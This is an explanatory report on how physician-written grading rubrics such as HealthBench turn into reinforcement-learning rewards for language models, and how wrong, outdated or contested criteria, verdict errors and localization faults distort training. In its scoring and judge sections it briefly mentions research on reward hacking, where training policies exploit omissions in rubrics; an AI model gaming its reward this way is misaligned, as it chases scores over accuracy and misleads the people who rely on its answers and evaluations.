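# Wrong and contested criteria in expert-written grading rubrics used to train AI

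## How does an expert's grading criterion become a training reward?

Developers do much of a language model's later training by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score answers by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Few questions for a doctor or a lawyer can be scored this way, because good answers to the same patient may have almost no sentences in common, and an answer may be poor even if nothing in it is false.

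For such tasks, many developers now use grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer to one task. Each criterion is a single statement that an answer either meets or does not, and it carries positive or negative points. A judge, usually a second language model, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these rubrics from the fixed lists of general principles that earlier methods applied to every task.

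Specialists write many of these criteria. Some of their criteria are wrong for the task, and others state one position that competent colleagues reject for good reasons. Both kinds enter the reward in the same way as sound criteria.

### Who writes the criteria

The best-known expert-written collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 as a test of medical advice. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic. Every conversation ends with a message from the user, and the rubric is used to grade the model's reply. Each criterion has a nonzero value between −10 and +10 and a label for the quality it concerns: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication or instruction following.

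Rubrics vary in length. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's criteria to the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, found a median of 12 criteria per item, with a range of 2 to 48. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Most were ones physicians had written for a single conversation, and the rest came from a small set of consensus criteria shared across many conversations.

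One case from the harder part of HealthBench gives the flavour. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after factor replacement, and that the blood pressure is dropping. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, list four criteria for the reply:

- +10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two
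- +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor
- +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation
- −10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help

Other groups build in more review. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese collection of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, a physician who had not written the case reviewed it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written rubrics. One expert drafts the task and a reference answer, and the criteria are derived from that answer. A second expert reviews the criteria, and a senior reviewer settles disputes. The person who wrote a criterion also grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In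 one case, the judge had marked down a poem for alliteration because it contained "his heart", so the writer revised the criterion to say what counts as alliteration.

The flip test is a good way to check whether the judge reads a criterion as its author meant it, but it doesn't test whether the author was right. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) criticizes evaluators of medical models for putting nearly all their measurement effort into the models' scores and very little into the validity of the rubrics.

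### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time. Training runs need far more verdicts, so some developers cut costs. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, receives the whole rubric in one prompt and returns true or false for every criterion. For a negative criterion, "true" means the bad behaviour is present, so the answer loses points.

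The score is then simple arithmetic:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points in the rubric)

Ravichandran and colleagues used the haemophilia rubric to grade their own product, a medical assistant. Its reply mentioned fluids but did not send the clinician for help or give a dose. The reply therefore earned 7 points and lost 10, and dividing the net −3 by the possible 25 gives a score of −0.12.

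Benchmarking and training handle negative scores differently. For the published benchmark figure, the evaluator averages scores over conversations and only then clips the mean to the range from 0 to 1, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. For training, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use the same ratio as the reward and let it fall below zero. If a developer clipped every answer at zero, a harmful answer and a merely useless one would earn the same reward, and the model could not learn to prefer the useless one.

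### From scores to updates

The model in training goes by the name of the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a source of answers. For each task the policy produces several answers, called rollouts, and the judge scores them all. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others in its group. Its central quantity is the advantage, which *DAPO* (2025) states as follows:

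advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far a single update can change the policy.

In an invented task, a user in Chicago writes that a friend has swollen lips and trouble breathing after a wasp sting, and that the friend carries an adrenaline injector. The rubric gives +10 for telling the user to inject the adrenaline at once, +5 for telling the user to call 911, and −8 for suggesting that the friend stand up or walk, which is dangerous in a severe allergic reaction. The maximum is 15 points. The policy produces four rollouts.

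| Rollout | Advice | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inject; call 911 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| B | Inject | 10 | 0.67 | +0.42 |
| C | Inject; call 911; walk to the door to meet the ambulance | 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| D | Call 911; walk to the door | 5 − 8 = −3 | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The mean score is 0.483. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.192, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.438. Rollout A's advantage is (1.00 − 0.483) ÷ 0.438, or 1.18.

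Rollout C earned almost half the available points, but the update still makes it very slightly less likely because the other rollouts scored higher on average. The advantage also applies to the whole rollout. Wang and colleagues point out that a single reward at the end of an answer does not identify which part earned it. D's sensible advice to call an ambulance therefore becomes less likely along with its dangerous advice to walk, and training distinguishes the two only over many groups. If all four rollouts had earned the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the task, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) notes.

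Not everyone uses HealthBench's ratio. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also gives points for each negative criterion that an answer avoids, and divides by the total of all points regardless of sign. Rollout D would then score 5/23 instead of −3/15. The advantages in the table would stay the same, because the change shifts and rescales every score in the group by the same amounts, and the advantage formula removes both effects. Other changes do matter. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) distills part of HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria and counts each relevant one as plus or minus one, which discards the physicians' weights. In another method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. That mark doesn't show how many points an answer lost on a particular criterion, so a bad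 criterion is harder to trace.

### What rubric training has achieved

That last method comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 rollouts per task, using rubrics that GPT-4o had written from reference answers. Its HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when a judge gave an overall mark without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, they compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones, training on about 3,500 HealthBench tasks and testing on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers, and 23.9% with an overall mark given without a rubric or reference answer. Using a rubric greatly improved the score, but the experiment detected no benefit from having a physician write it.

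Later studies reported larger gains. Mehta and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters on about 900 expert-written tasks and raised the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model roughly sixty times its size that had not received this training. They ran the training once, and their employer has an interest in the outcome. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose score on HealthBench Hard rose from 23.80 to 51.48, above every proprietary model in the comparison. Rubric training was one of several stages, and another language model had written the rubrics. NAVER also cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, in which rubric training raised the HealthBench Hard score from 9.46 to 33.17 while accuracy on a test of medical knowledge fell from 22.41 to 17.55.

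These figures need to be read with caution because they are mostly scores on another rubric. When the same pool of physicians writes the training and test criteria, a model that learns a mistake common to the pool scores higher on both. Gains on tests from other sources are better evidence of real improvement. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of 7% on a multiple-choice science test, and Mehta and colleagues report gains of 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two instruction-following tests by other groups.

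### Three causes of a low score

A low score can mean that the answer was weak. Rollout D scored low because it left out the one treatment that could save the friend's life, which is the kind of failure rubric grading is meant to penalize.

It can also mean that the judge was wrong. Suppose rollout C had said "do not let your friend walk to the door" and the judge overlooked the "not". This would be a verdict error, a mistake about whether an answer meets a criterion. With the correct verdict, C would have scored 1.00 and its advantage would have been +0.78 instead of −0.04. The other advantages would also have changed, because all four depend on the same mean. A's, for example, would have fallen from +1.18 to +0.78.

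Verdict errors are common enough to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, 10.3% of verdicts gave credit where the majority did not, and 6.8% withheld credit where the majority gave it. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, these rates were 4.8% and 3.2%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) traces frontier judges' errors mainly to accepting partial matches as full ones and adding requirements that the criterion does not contain.

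If the user is in Osaka instead of Chicago and the rubric is unchanged, it still rewards naming 911, although Japan's emergency number is 119. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had to replace details like this in *JHealthBench-L* when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japanese users. If all four rollouts recommend the injection and none has the friend walk, but two name 119 and two name 911, the correct pair scores 0.67 and the incorrect pair 1.00. The advantages are −1 and +1, so the update teaches the policy to give the wrong number even though the judge made no mistake. The criterion carries only five points, but even one point would produce the same advantages when nothing else separates the rollouts, because the formula divides out the size of the gap.

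Because the fault here lies in the criterion, the usual remedy for verdict errors, a stronger judge, does not help. A stronger judge only applies the mistaken criterion more faithfully, and a panel of frontier models reading the same rubric will correctly agree that the answer with 119 fails to name 911. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, also concludes that a better judge does not repair a badly specified rubric. The evidence it cites, from Mahmoud and colleagues, concerns rubrics with important omissions that policies can exploit, not rubrics with false criteria.

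A faulty criterion can be either wrong or contested. A wrong criterion is one that no informed specialist would defend for this task once shown the relevant facts. For example, the author of the criterion that requires telling a user in Osaka to call 911 would withdraw it on learning where the user was. A contested criterion is one that some informed specialists defend and others reject, with reasons on each side that survive scrutiny. A criterion that awards points for a particular blood-pressure target in a frail 85-year-old could well be contested. More facts about the patient may not change the author's mind, and if a colleague with the opposite view rewrote the criterion, the new version would be just as open to objection.

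## In what ways can a criterion be wrong?

A criterion is wrong if no informed specialist would defend it for the task. An informed specialist knows everything that bears on the criterion: the conversation, the user's country, the date, the current evidence and the rest of the rubric. A true statement can still be a wrong criterion if it doesn't suit the task. The specialist also judges the points along with the text, because negative points for good advice penalize responses that give it.

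This definition excludes some faults that also distort scores. For example, a rubric may lack a criterion it needs, even if every criterion it contains is sound. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single clinical errors, such as a hundredfold error in a dose, in otherwise unchanged answers to HealthBench questions. The original and faulty versions often got the same score from the rubrics.

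A criterion may also be clumsy without being wrong. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's collection of 525 conversations with clinicians, for combining several requirements. Splitting these criteria changed the models' scores. But the researchers acknowledge that a physician may have meant to award all the points for any one item on a list.

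### How Japanese physicians reviewed HealthBench

Many of the clearest cases come from JHealthBench-L, a Japanese version of part of HealthBench that Hisada and colleagues released in November 2026. They chose consultations in which a patient or another layperson asks for advice. GPT-5.5 translated each conversation and rubric, then searched Japanese sources and drafted a version adapted to Japanese practice. A specialist physician compared both Japanese versions with the original and, for each criterion, adopted one of the two, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. Two other physicians independently reviewed the result without knowing whether each text came from the translation, the draft or the specialist. A group of coauthors that included physicians settled the remaining disputes. The finished set has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria.

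Of the 1,020 criteria that both reviewers assessed, both passed 955, or 93.6%. A specialist had already revised these criteria, so the pass rate is not evidence that HealthBench's original criteria were sound. The researchers counted 67 flagged items and traced about a third to the original rubrics, about 18 to the localized drafts and about five to the translation.

### Faults inside the rubric

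A criterion can have the wrong sign, penalizing an answer it should reward. In one example, a user writes that a patient has severe chest pain, sweating and falling blood pressure, and asks whether to call an air ambulance. The rubric deducted 8 points from an answer that told the user to follow the dispatcher's instructions, stay on the line and keep watch over the patient. The final review changed the −8 to +8.

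A criterion can have the right sign but a wrong word in its text. Another user demands a yes or no on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. The rubric gives +10 to an answer that "incorrectly states" that the mix cannot definitely do so. That statement is correct, so a judge who reads the criterion literally will give the right answer no points. A neighbouring criterion gives +2 for a concise reply that the mix can cure migraines, so under these two criteria the wrong answer would score higher. The final version replaces "incorrectly" with "correctly" and +2 with −2.

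Other criteria are unfinished. In a rubric for a question about doing squats every day, a criterion worth −7 reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." The localized version is "uses overly technical terms", which a judge can apply.

It is harder to decide what to do with a +5 criterion for containing no factually incorrect information, which appears in eight of the 79 rubrics. One reviewer called it unjudgeable and proposed deleting it, but the final review kept it. The criterion does not tell the judge which facts to check, and clinicians apply such criteria inconsistently. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) found that two clinicians judging the factual accuracy of the same HealthBench answer disagreed in 1,258 of 5,105 cases, or about 25%. Still, the criterion's aim is sound and some physicians chose to keep it, so it does not meet the definition of a wrong criterion.

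Duplicate criteria are wrong together, even if each is medically sound, because they count the same thing twice. A rubric on leg cramps gives 9 points for advising the user to see a doctor within days if the cramps are severe and persistent, and 10 for advising immediate care if there are signs of a blood clot. It also subtracts 9 and 10 points for omitting the same advice. An answer with both pieces of advice therefore scores 38 points more than an answer with neither, twice the gap that the positive criteria alone would create. The physicians deleted the two negative criteria.

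Contradictions can arise when several physicians write criteria for the same conversation and nobody reconciles them. One HealthBench rubric both rewards and penalizes advice to skip doses of an antidepressant. Another covers a conversation in which a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two of its criteria, worth +7 each, reward general lifestyle advice and a list of checks for other conditions, from diabetes to hearing loss, while others penalize straying from the question.

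A reviewer rewrote both +7 criteria to reward safety advice that stays on topic. One now gives credit for explaining that blood in the stool or unexplained weight loss calls for a medical visit, not a screening test. The other gives credit for explaining that a negative stool test should be repeated yearly and a positive one followed by a colonoscopy. The contradiction had to be fixed and this was a reasonable way to do it, but a specialist in preventive medicine might well defend a broad list of checks at age 50 and remove the penalties instead.

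A careful reader without medical training can find many of these faults, and so can a language model. While drafting the Japanese versions, GPT-5.5 flagged five cases for human review, three of them because of defects in the original or the translation. Only the physicians caught clinical redundancy and overly specific requirements.

### False content and the appeal to guidelines

A criterion can be complete and consistent but still false. Finding this out takes evidence from outside the rubric, and that evidence may be inconclusive. In the leg-cramp rubric, the Japanese reviewers questioned a +5 criterion that lists low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes of cramps, and a −7 criterion that penalizes applying cold. The final version keeps both, with notes. A reviewer's doubt does not make a criterion wrong, because another specialist may have a good answer to it.

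Kaul and Khurshid looked for false content on a larger scale by comparing all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines and other authoritative documents. They searched with a Gemini model and inspected its results by hand. They set aside 150 criteria on non-clinical matters such as formatting. A specific passage supported 881 of the remaining 985. For 67, the document consulted had no relevant information, and for 9 it stated that evidence or consensus was lacking. The documents contradicted the other 28.

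Those 28 criteria are possible mistakes for a specialist to check. Kaul and Khurshid allow for an error rate of up to 3% in their classification, or about 30 criteria. A criterion may also contradict a guideline because the guideline is out of date.

Their comparison is relevant to an earlier criticism of the original HealthBench. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that it relies on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence, and so risks turning regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into standards. They consider the risk greatest in low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines there may differ from the rubrics and the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking criteria to specific versions of clinical guidelines, weighting them by the strength of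 the evidence and allowing exceptions for local context. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its rubrics to the hierarchy of medical evidence.

Mutisya and colleagues identify a risk but, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, they ran no evaluation, so they did not measure how often it leads to an error. In HealthBench Professional, at least, physicians' criteria usually agree with the guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that 86% do, after allowing for mistakes, while the large studies they cite find that only about 55% to 60% of actual care follows guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid have the opposite worry from Mutisya and colleagues, that physicians who write criteria may defer to documents and leave out what they know from practice.

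Linking criteria to guidelines would still help, because anyone could then see which country and year a criterion came from, though not whether it suits the patient.

### Scope errors

Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often missed her medicines. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, followed the guidelines and recommended a higher dose of her diuretic. Her physician had recognized the swelling as a side effect of another drug, diltiazem, and treated her successfully by stopping it and reducing the diuretic. A criterion that rewarded raising the diuretic dose would be wrong in her case, even though it would be right for many patients with heart failure.

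A criterion has a scope error when it is wrong for the task but would be right for another patient, place or time. Outdated criteria are one example. In 2022, a Florida lawyer might have written a criterion that rewards telling an injured client that they have four years to sue for negligence. That was correct then, but in March 2023 the state cut the deadline to two years for new claims. The criterion is still right for a client injured in 2022 but wrong for one injured in 2024.

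The chest-pain case in JHealthBench-L shows how a criterion can be wrong outside the country it was written for. The original conversation is in Brazilian Portuguese, and a criterion worth +9 requires the answer to give the Brazilian emergency numbers 191, 192 and 193. Hisada and colleagues gave 18 models the conversation in Japanese and collected three answers from each. They then graded all 54 answers twice, once with a plain translation of the original rubric and once with the version physicians had adapted for Japan.

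None of the 54 answers met the emergency-number criterion in the translated rubric, but 48 met it in the localized rubric, which requires Japan's emergency number, 119. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not give the number.

One answer, from Claude Opus 5.5, told the user to call 119, avoid driving and consult the Japanese advice line #7119. It scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, partly because it didn't suggest aspirin. It scored 0.84 with the localized rubric, although only four of the 25 verdicts had changed.

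The Brazilian criterion was appropriate for a user in Brazil. It became wrong when the researchers applied it to a user in Japan to measure the effect. The case is therefore evidence of what happens when people reuse a rubric elsewhere, not of a mistake by the physician who wrote it.

Replacing the foreign names is not always enough. Hisada and colleagues describe an Italian case about a cough syrup whose Japanese counterpart has different ingredients. If an editor changed only the drug's name, the criterion would penalize an accurate statement about the Japanese syrup. The final reviewers also found five criteria that looked Japanese but kept a foreign assumption. One type of error was naming a Japanese institution that does not provide the service in question.

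Such differences go well beyond telephone numbers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tests models on differences between 82 pairs of US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work. Both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so differences with poorer countries are probably larger.

An earlier study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), used a Gemini model to estimate how much of HealthBench would need changes for Japan. The model classified 4,106 of the 5,000 conversations as directly usable, but only 1,956 of their rubrics. It classified another 2,855 rubrics as needing adjustment and 189 as unusable. One unsuitable criterion can be enough to make a whole rubric need adjustment, so these figures don't mean that most criteria were wrong for Japan.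 In JHealthBench-L, two language models compared the translated and final texts and consistently classified 335 of the 1,022 criteria, about a third, as adapted to Japanese conditions. That share may be high for HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that seemed to need major changes.

### Why stable rankings can hide wrong criteria

In JHealthBench-L, the 18 models ranked in much the same order under the translated and localized rubrics (Kendall's tau was 0.817, where 1 means identical rankings). The average score rose by only 0.027 after localization. These figures alone do not establish that the translated rubrics were good enough.

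The result is different for individual verdicts. For the 44 consultations whose conversation was the same in both versions, Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with each rubric. On criteria with modified text, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped. Some would have flipped anyway because the judge isn't perfectly consistent. On unchanged criteria, 7.3% of verdicts differed between gradings, which leaves about ten percentage points attributable to the modifications. The flip rate was 25.5% for criteria adapted to Japan and 10.7% for those that GPT-5.5 had only retranslated in different words.

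The chest-pain case helps explain why so many changes had so little effect on the ranking. All 54 answers missed the same 9 points under the translated rubric, and a loss shared by every model cannot change their order. Claude's score on that consultation rose by 0.33, but averaged over 79 consultations, this adds only about 0.004 to its overall score. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out.

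Other audits have also found that model rankings are stable. *Are We Grading Properly?* split every bundled criterion in HealthBench Professional, which lowered the scores of six models by up to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking.

A stable ranking may be enough for choosing between models, but it is a poor guide to whether a rubric is fit for training. In training, a wrong criterion that only some rollouts meet can decide which rollouts become more likely, as with the emergency number in Osaka.

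### How common are wrong criteria?

The published audits don't establish a general error rate, because they differ in who wrote the answers or criteria, who checked them and how the researchers chose the sample. JHealthBench-L gives a rough figure for one set of physician-written criteria: a third of 67 flagged items, or about 22, is 2% of the criteria reviewed. That is probably too low for the original rubrics, since the first specialist had already corrected some faults. The two models that classified the changes put 58 criteria, or 6%, in a category for general improvements, but that category includes more than corrections of errors. Hisada and colleagues warn that they did not draw a probability sample, so neither percentage applies to HealthBench as a whole.

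*ObGynLongBench* (2026) is a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about obstetric and gynaecological records. Three resident physicians who had not helped to build it each checked 100 randomly sampled answers against the full patient history. Each judged one or two answers incorrect and between one and five uncertain. Two errors in 100 answers are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. Answers to closed questions like these are easier to check than a criterion about what good advice should contain.

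Error rates are much higher in answer keys that software produced. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, audited a test of 400 questions about hospital records. A language-processing program had generated the reference answers, and a physician had made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician who also designed the benchmark, checked 120 questions and judged 56% of their reference answers defective. Two outside physicians who assessed 100 items put the rate at 61% and 64%. Many of the defects arose because the program took "history of" heart failure to mean that the condition had resolved, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition.

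*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in MedCalc-Bench, which tests the calculation of medical risk scores. GPT-4 had extracted the patient data used to calculate the benchmark's answers. When several runs of a newer model recalculated them, at least 27% of the original answers appeared wrong or impossible to calculate from the record. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing the original or recalculated answer, and agreed with the original in only 20%. Because these cases were chosen for being disputed, the 20% figure doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Both audits provide little evidence about criteria that physicians write themselves.

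The choice of sample matters just as much for exam questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the official answers to 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the official answer, examined each objection. Objections to 125 answers (about 20%) survived. But 552 of the questions were chosen because leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models had missed them, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The audit's categories also included answers with an equally defensible alternative, which would be contested rather than wrong.

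None of these audits covers answer keys written by lawyers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest check outside medicine, and it examined expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that a panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, and no human specialists confirmed its judgements. Even a human panel might not settle how many points each criterion should carry, because competent professionals often disagree about how much each part of a good answer should count.

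## When is a criterion one defensible position among several?

Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for advising a healthy 80-year-old with no history of heart disease to start a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Some specialists would defend that criterion and others would reject it. The criterion is contested if both sides are informed and have reasons that hold up under scrutiny.

The specialists must disagree about the same task. A cardiologist who recommends statins for a 60-year-old doesn't contradict a geriatrician who doubts their value for an 80-year-old. The specialists must also disagree about the criterion itself, including how many points it is worth. A doctor might prescribe the statin and still object to a rubric that gives no credit to an answer advising against it.

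### Informed specialists and good reasons

A criterion is contested only if the specialists on each side know the task, the current evidence and the other side's best arguments. Otherwise the disagreement might disappear once the two sides talked. Even senior specialists may not be this well informed. For example, a cardiologist with thirty years' experience may not have read the research on people over 75.

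A reason survives scrutiny if its factual claims are correct, it applies to the patient or client in the task, and the expert who holds it can still answer objections, even if the other side isn't persuaded. "I was trained to do it this way" doesn't survive, because the training may have been mistaken. English courts apply a comparable test to expert opinion in negligence cases.

Two sources that contradict each other are therefore only a reason to look further. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that take opposite sides on a health question, and answered each question yes or no based on scientific evidence. On their account, one document in every pair is wrong. But some of the answers are less settled than that suggests. They answer yes to whether coffee can help with weight loss, though the analysis they cite concludes only that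 caffeine might help.

Popularity doesn't determine whether a criterion is contested either. In the mid-1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, although Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had published evidence for a bacterial cause. A criterion that penalized any mention of bacteria would have been contested, even though most doctors would have approved of it. Conversely, many doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds, but few would defend a criterion that rewards it.

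Even unanimous advice may have little evidence behind it. *The Systematic Guideline Review* compared guidelines on chronic heart failure and found 25 recommendations on which they agreed, 14 of which rested on weak evidence or expert consensus. A criterion based on one of those 14 is uncontested as long as no informed specialist rejects it, but one new trial could make it contested.

### Why practice variation proves little

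The study of practice variation, the differences in what competent professionals do for similar cases, owes much to the work of the physician John Wennberg and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn. In a 1973 article in *Science*, they compared 13 areas of Vermont, each served by its own hospital or hospitals. The number of people who had their tonsils removed in a year ranged from 13 per 10,000 residents in the lowest area to 151 in the highest. Differences in illness could hardly explain a gap that large between neighbouring communities.

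We can't tell from the figures whether the doctors had a defensible disagreement or whether some of them were operating on children who didn't need it. Later events suggest the second. When Wennberg and his colleagues showed Vermont's doctors their own rates, tonsillectomies fell sharply. Doctors who operated less after seeing their rates had probably been following a habit. The operation was also losing favour nationally, so the feedback may not explain the whole drop.

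Wennberg later distinguished two kinds of care. In "effective care", the benefits so clearly exceed the harms that almost every eligible patient should receive the treatment, and variation in care means that some doctors are failing their patients. In "preference-sensitive care", there is more than one reasonable option, and the choice should depend on what the patient values. Even then, variation may reflect the doctor's preferences instead of the patient's.

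The same caution applies to the studies Kaul and Khurshid cite on how often care follows guidelines. Some departures are sensible exceptions and others are lapses, and distinguishing them requires asking the doctors for their reasons and checking whether those reasons hold up.

### Where legitimate disagreement comes from

Guidelines are more useful than practice figures for this purpose because their authors usually have to explain their recommendations. In *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (2025), Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues reviewed 26 guidelines on preventing heart attacks and strokes in people without cardiovascular disease. They sorted the recommendations into 124 clusters, each answering one clinical question, and compared their content, strength and supporting evidence. The recommendations were consistent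 in 44 clusters and inconsistent in 80.

Although guidelines were inconsistent on two-thirds of questions, they contradicted each other on fewer. The inconsistency was slight in 57 of the 80 inconsistent clusters and high in only 11. In 29 of the 44 consistent clusters, the guidelines agreed on what to do but disagreed about the evidence.

Statins for people over 75 were among the 11. One guideline suggested considering them for people without diabetes whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 7.5%. Another found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms at that age. The guidelines disagree about what to do when evidence is thin, which makes the criterion for the 80-year-old a good candidate for being contested. More evidence does not always end such disputes. In the heart failure review, eight of the nine inconsistent recommendations differed in how the guideline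 authors evaluated the research findings. Chapman, Breslin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk*, likewise note that international guidelines on cardiovascular prevention make different recommendations from similar evidence.

Specialists can also agree on the facts but **weigh benefits and harms differently**. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. They translated the recommendations into logical rules and used a program to find conflicting pairs. Only 37 pairs gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients. Another 2,442 conflicted only when a patient met the conditions of both rules, for example by having both chronic kidney disease and low blood pressure. For that patient,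 a doctor has to weigh long-term kidney protection against the immediate danger of a further fall in blood pressure.

A doctor can accept both facts and still have to decide which matters more. But the count of 2,442 doesn't measure how many questions are contested, because one recommendation can appear in many pairs, and specialists who saw the actual patient might all make the same choice.

**Differences in resources** are harder to classify. Four of the guidelines that Bredehorst and colleagues reviewed suggest PCSK9 inhibitors, a newer and costlier class of drug, for some high-risk patients whose cholesterol stays high despite other treatment, but concerns remain about cost and long-term safety. A criterion that requires one of these drugs has a scope error if the patient's health service doesn't supply them, but it is contested if specialists within one health service disagree about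 whether the benefit justifies the price.

Lawyers also disagree when **the law is unsettled**. Until June 2021, US federal appeals courts were split over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit applied the law to an employee who was allowed to use a government database but looked people up for personal reasons. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that people do not violate this provision by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The Supreme Court then adopted the narrower reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States*.

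A split between courts makes a criterion contested only where no ruling binds the user, and only until a higher court decides. For example, a 2019 rubric might reward telling an employee that it is a federal crime to look up a former partner in the company's customer database against company policy. That criterion was right for a user in Miami, where *Rodriguez* was binding, wrong for one in San Francisco because of *Nosal*, and contested in Philadelphia, where the federal appeals court had not settled the question. It has been wrong nationwide since *Van Buren*.

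### The dispute over exercise therapy

Several of these sources of disagreement affect the debate over how to treat myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). People with this long-term illness have severe exhaustion, and even mild exertion can make their symptoms worse for days or weeks. Graded exercise therapy starts with the amount of activity a patient can manage and gradually increases it.

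In October 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, reversed its earlier support for the therapy. NICE's committee considered the trials, patients' reports of harm and its own members' experience. The new guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, tells clinicians not to offer any programme with fixed increases in activity, but still allows a flexible, personalized programme under a specialist physiotherapist for patients who want one.

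NICE advises against the therapy, but the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) leaves the question open and asks for better trials. IQWiG's *ME/CFS* (2023) relies on two trials in people with mild to moderate illness, in which the therapy had small average advantages over standard care. For example, many patients could walk a few metres further in six minutes. IQWiG had found a hint of benefit in its preliminary report in 2022. It withdrew that conclusion in the final report because the trials could not rule out serious side effects, and said nobody could yet reliably weigh the benefits against the harms.

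The two bodies also differ over cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. IQWiG sees a hint of short- and medium-term benefit, including for fatigue, while NICE recommends it only for managing symptoms, improving functioning and reducing distress. In *ARCagent*, Chen (2026) built a question-answering system around conflicting ME/CFS guidelines and rated this conflict the most serious among them. But both bodies say the therapy is not a cure, and IQWiG describes it as a way to cope better, so the conflict is narrower than Chen's rating suggests.

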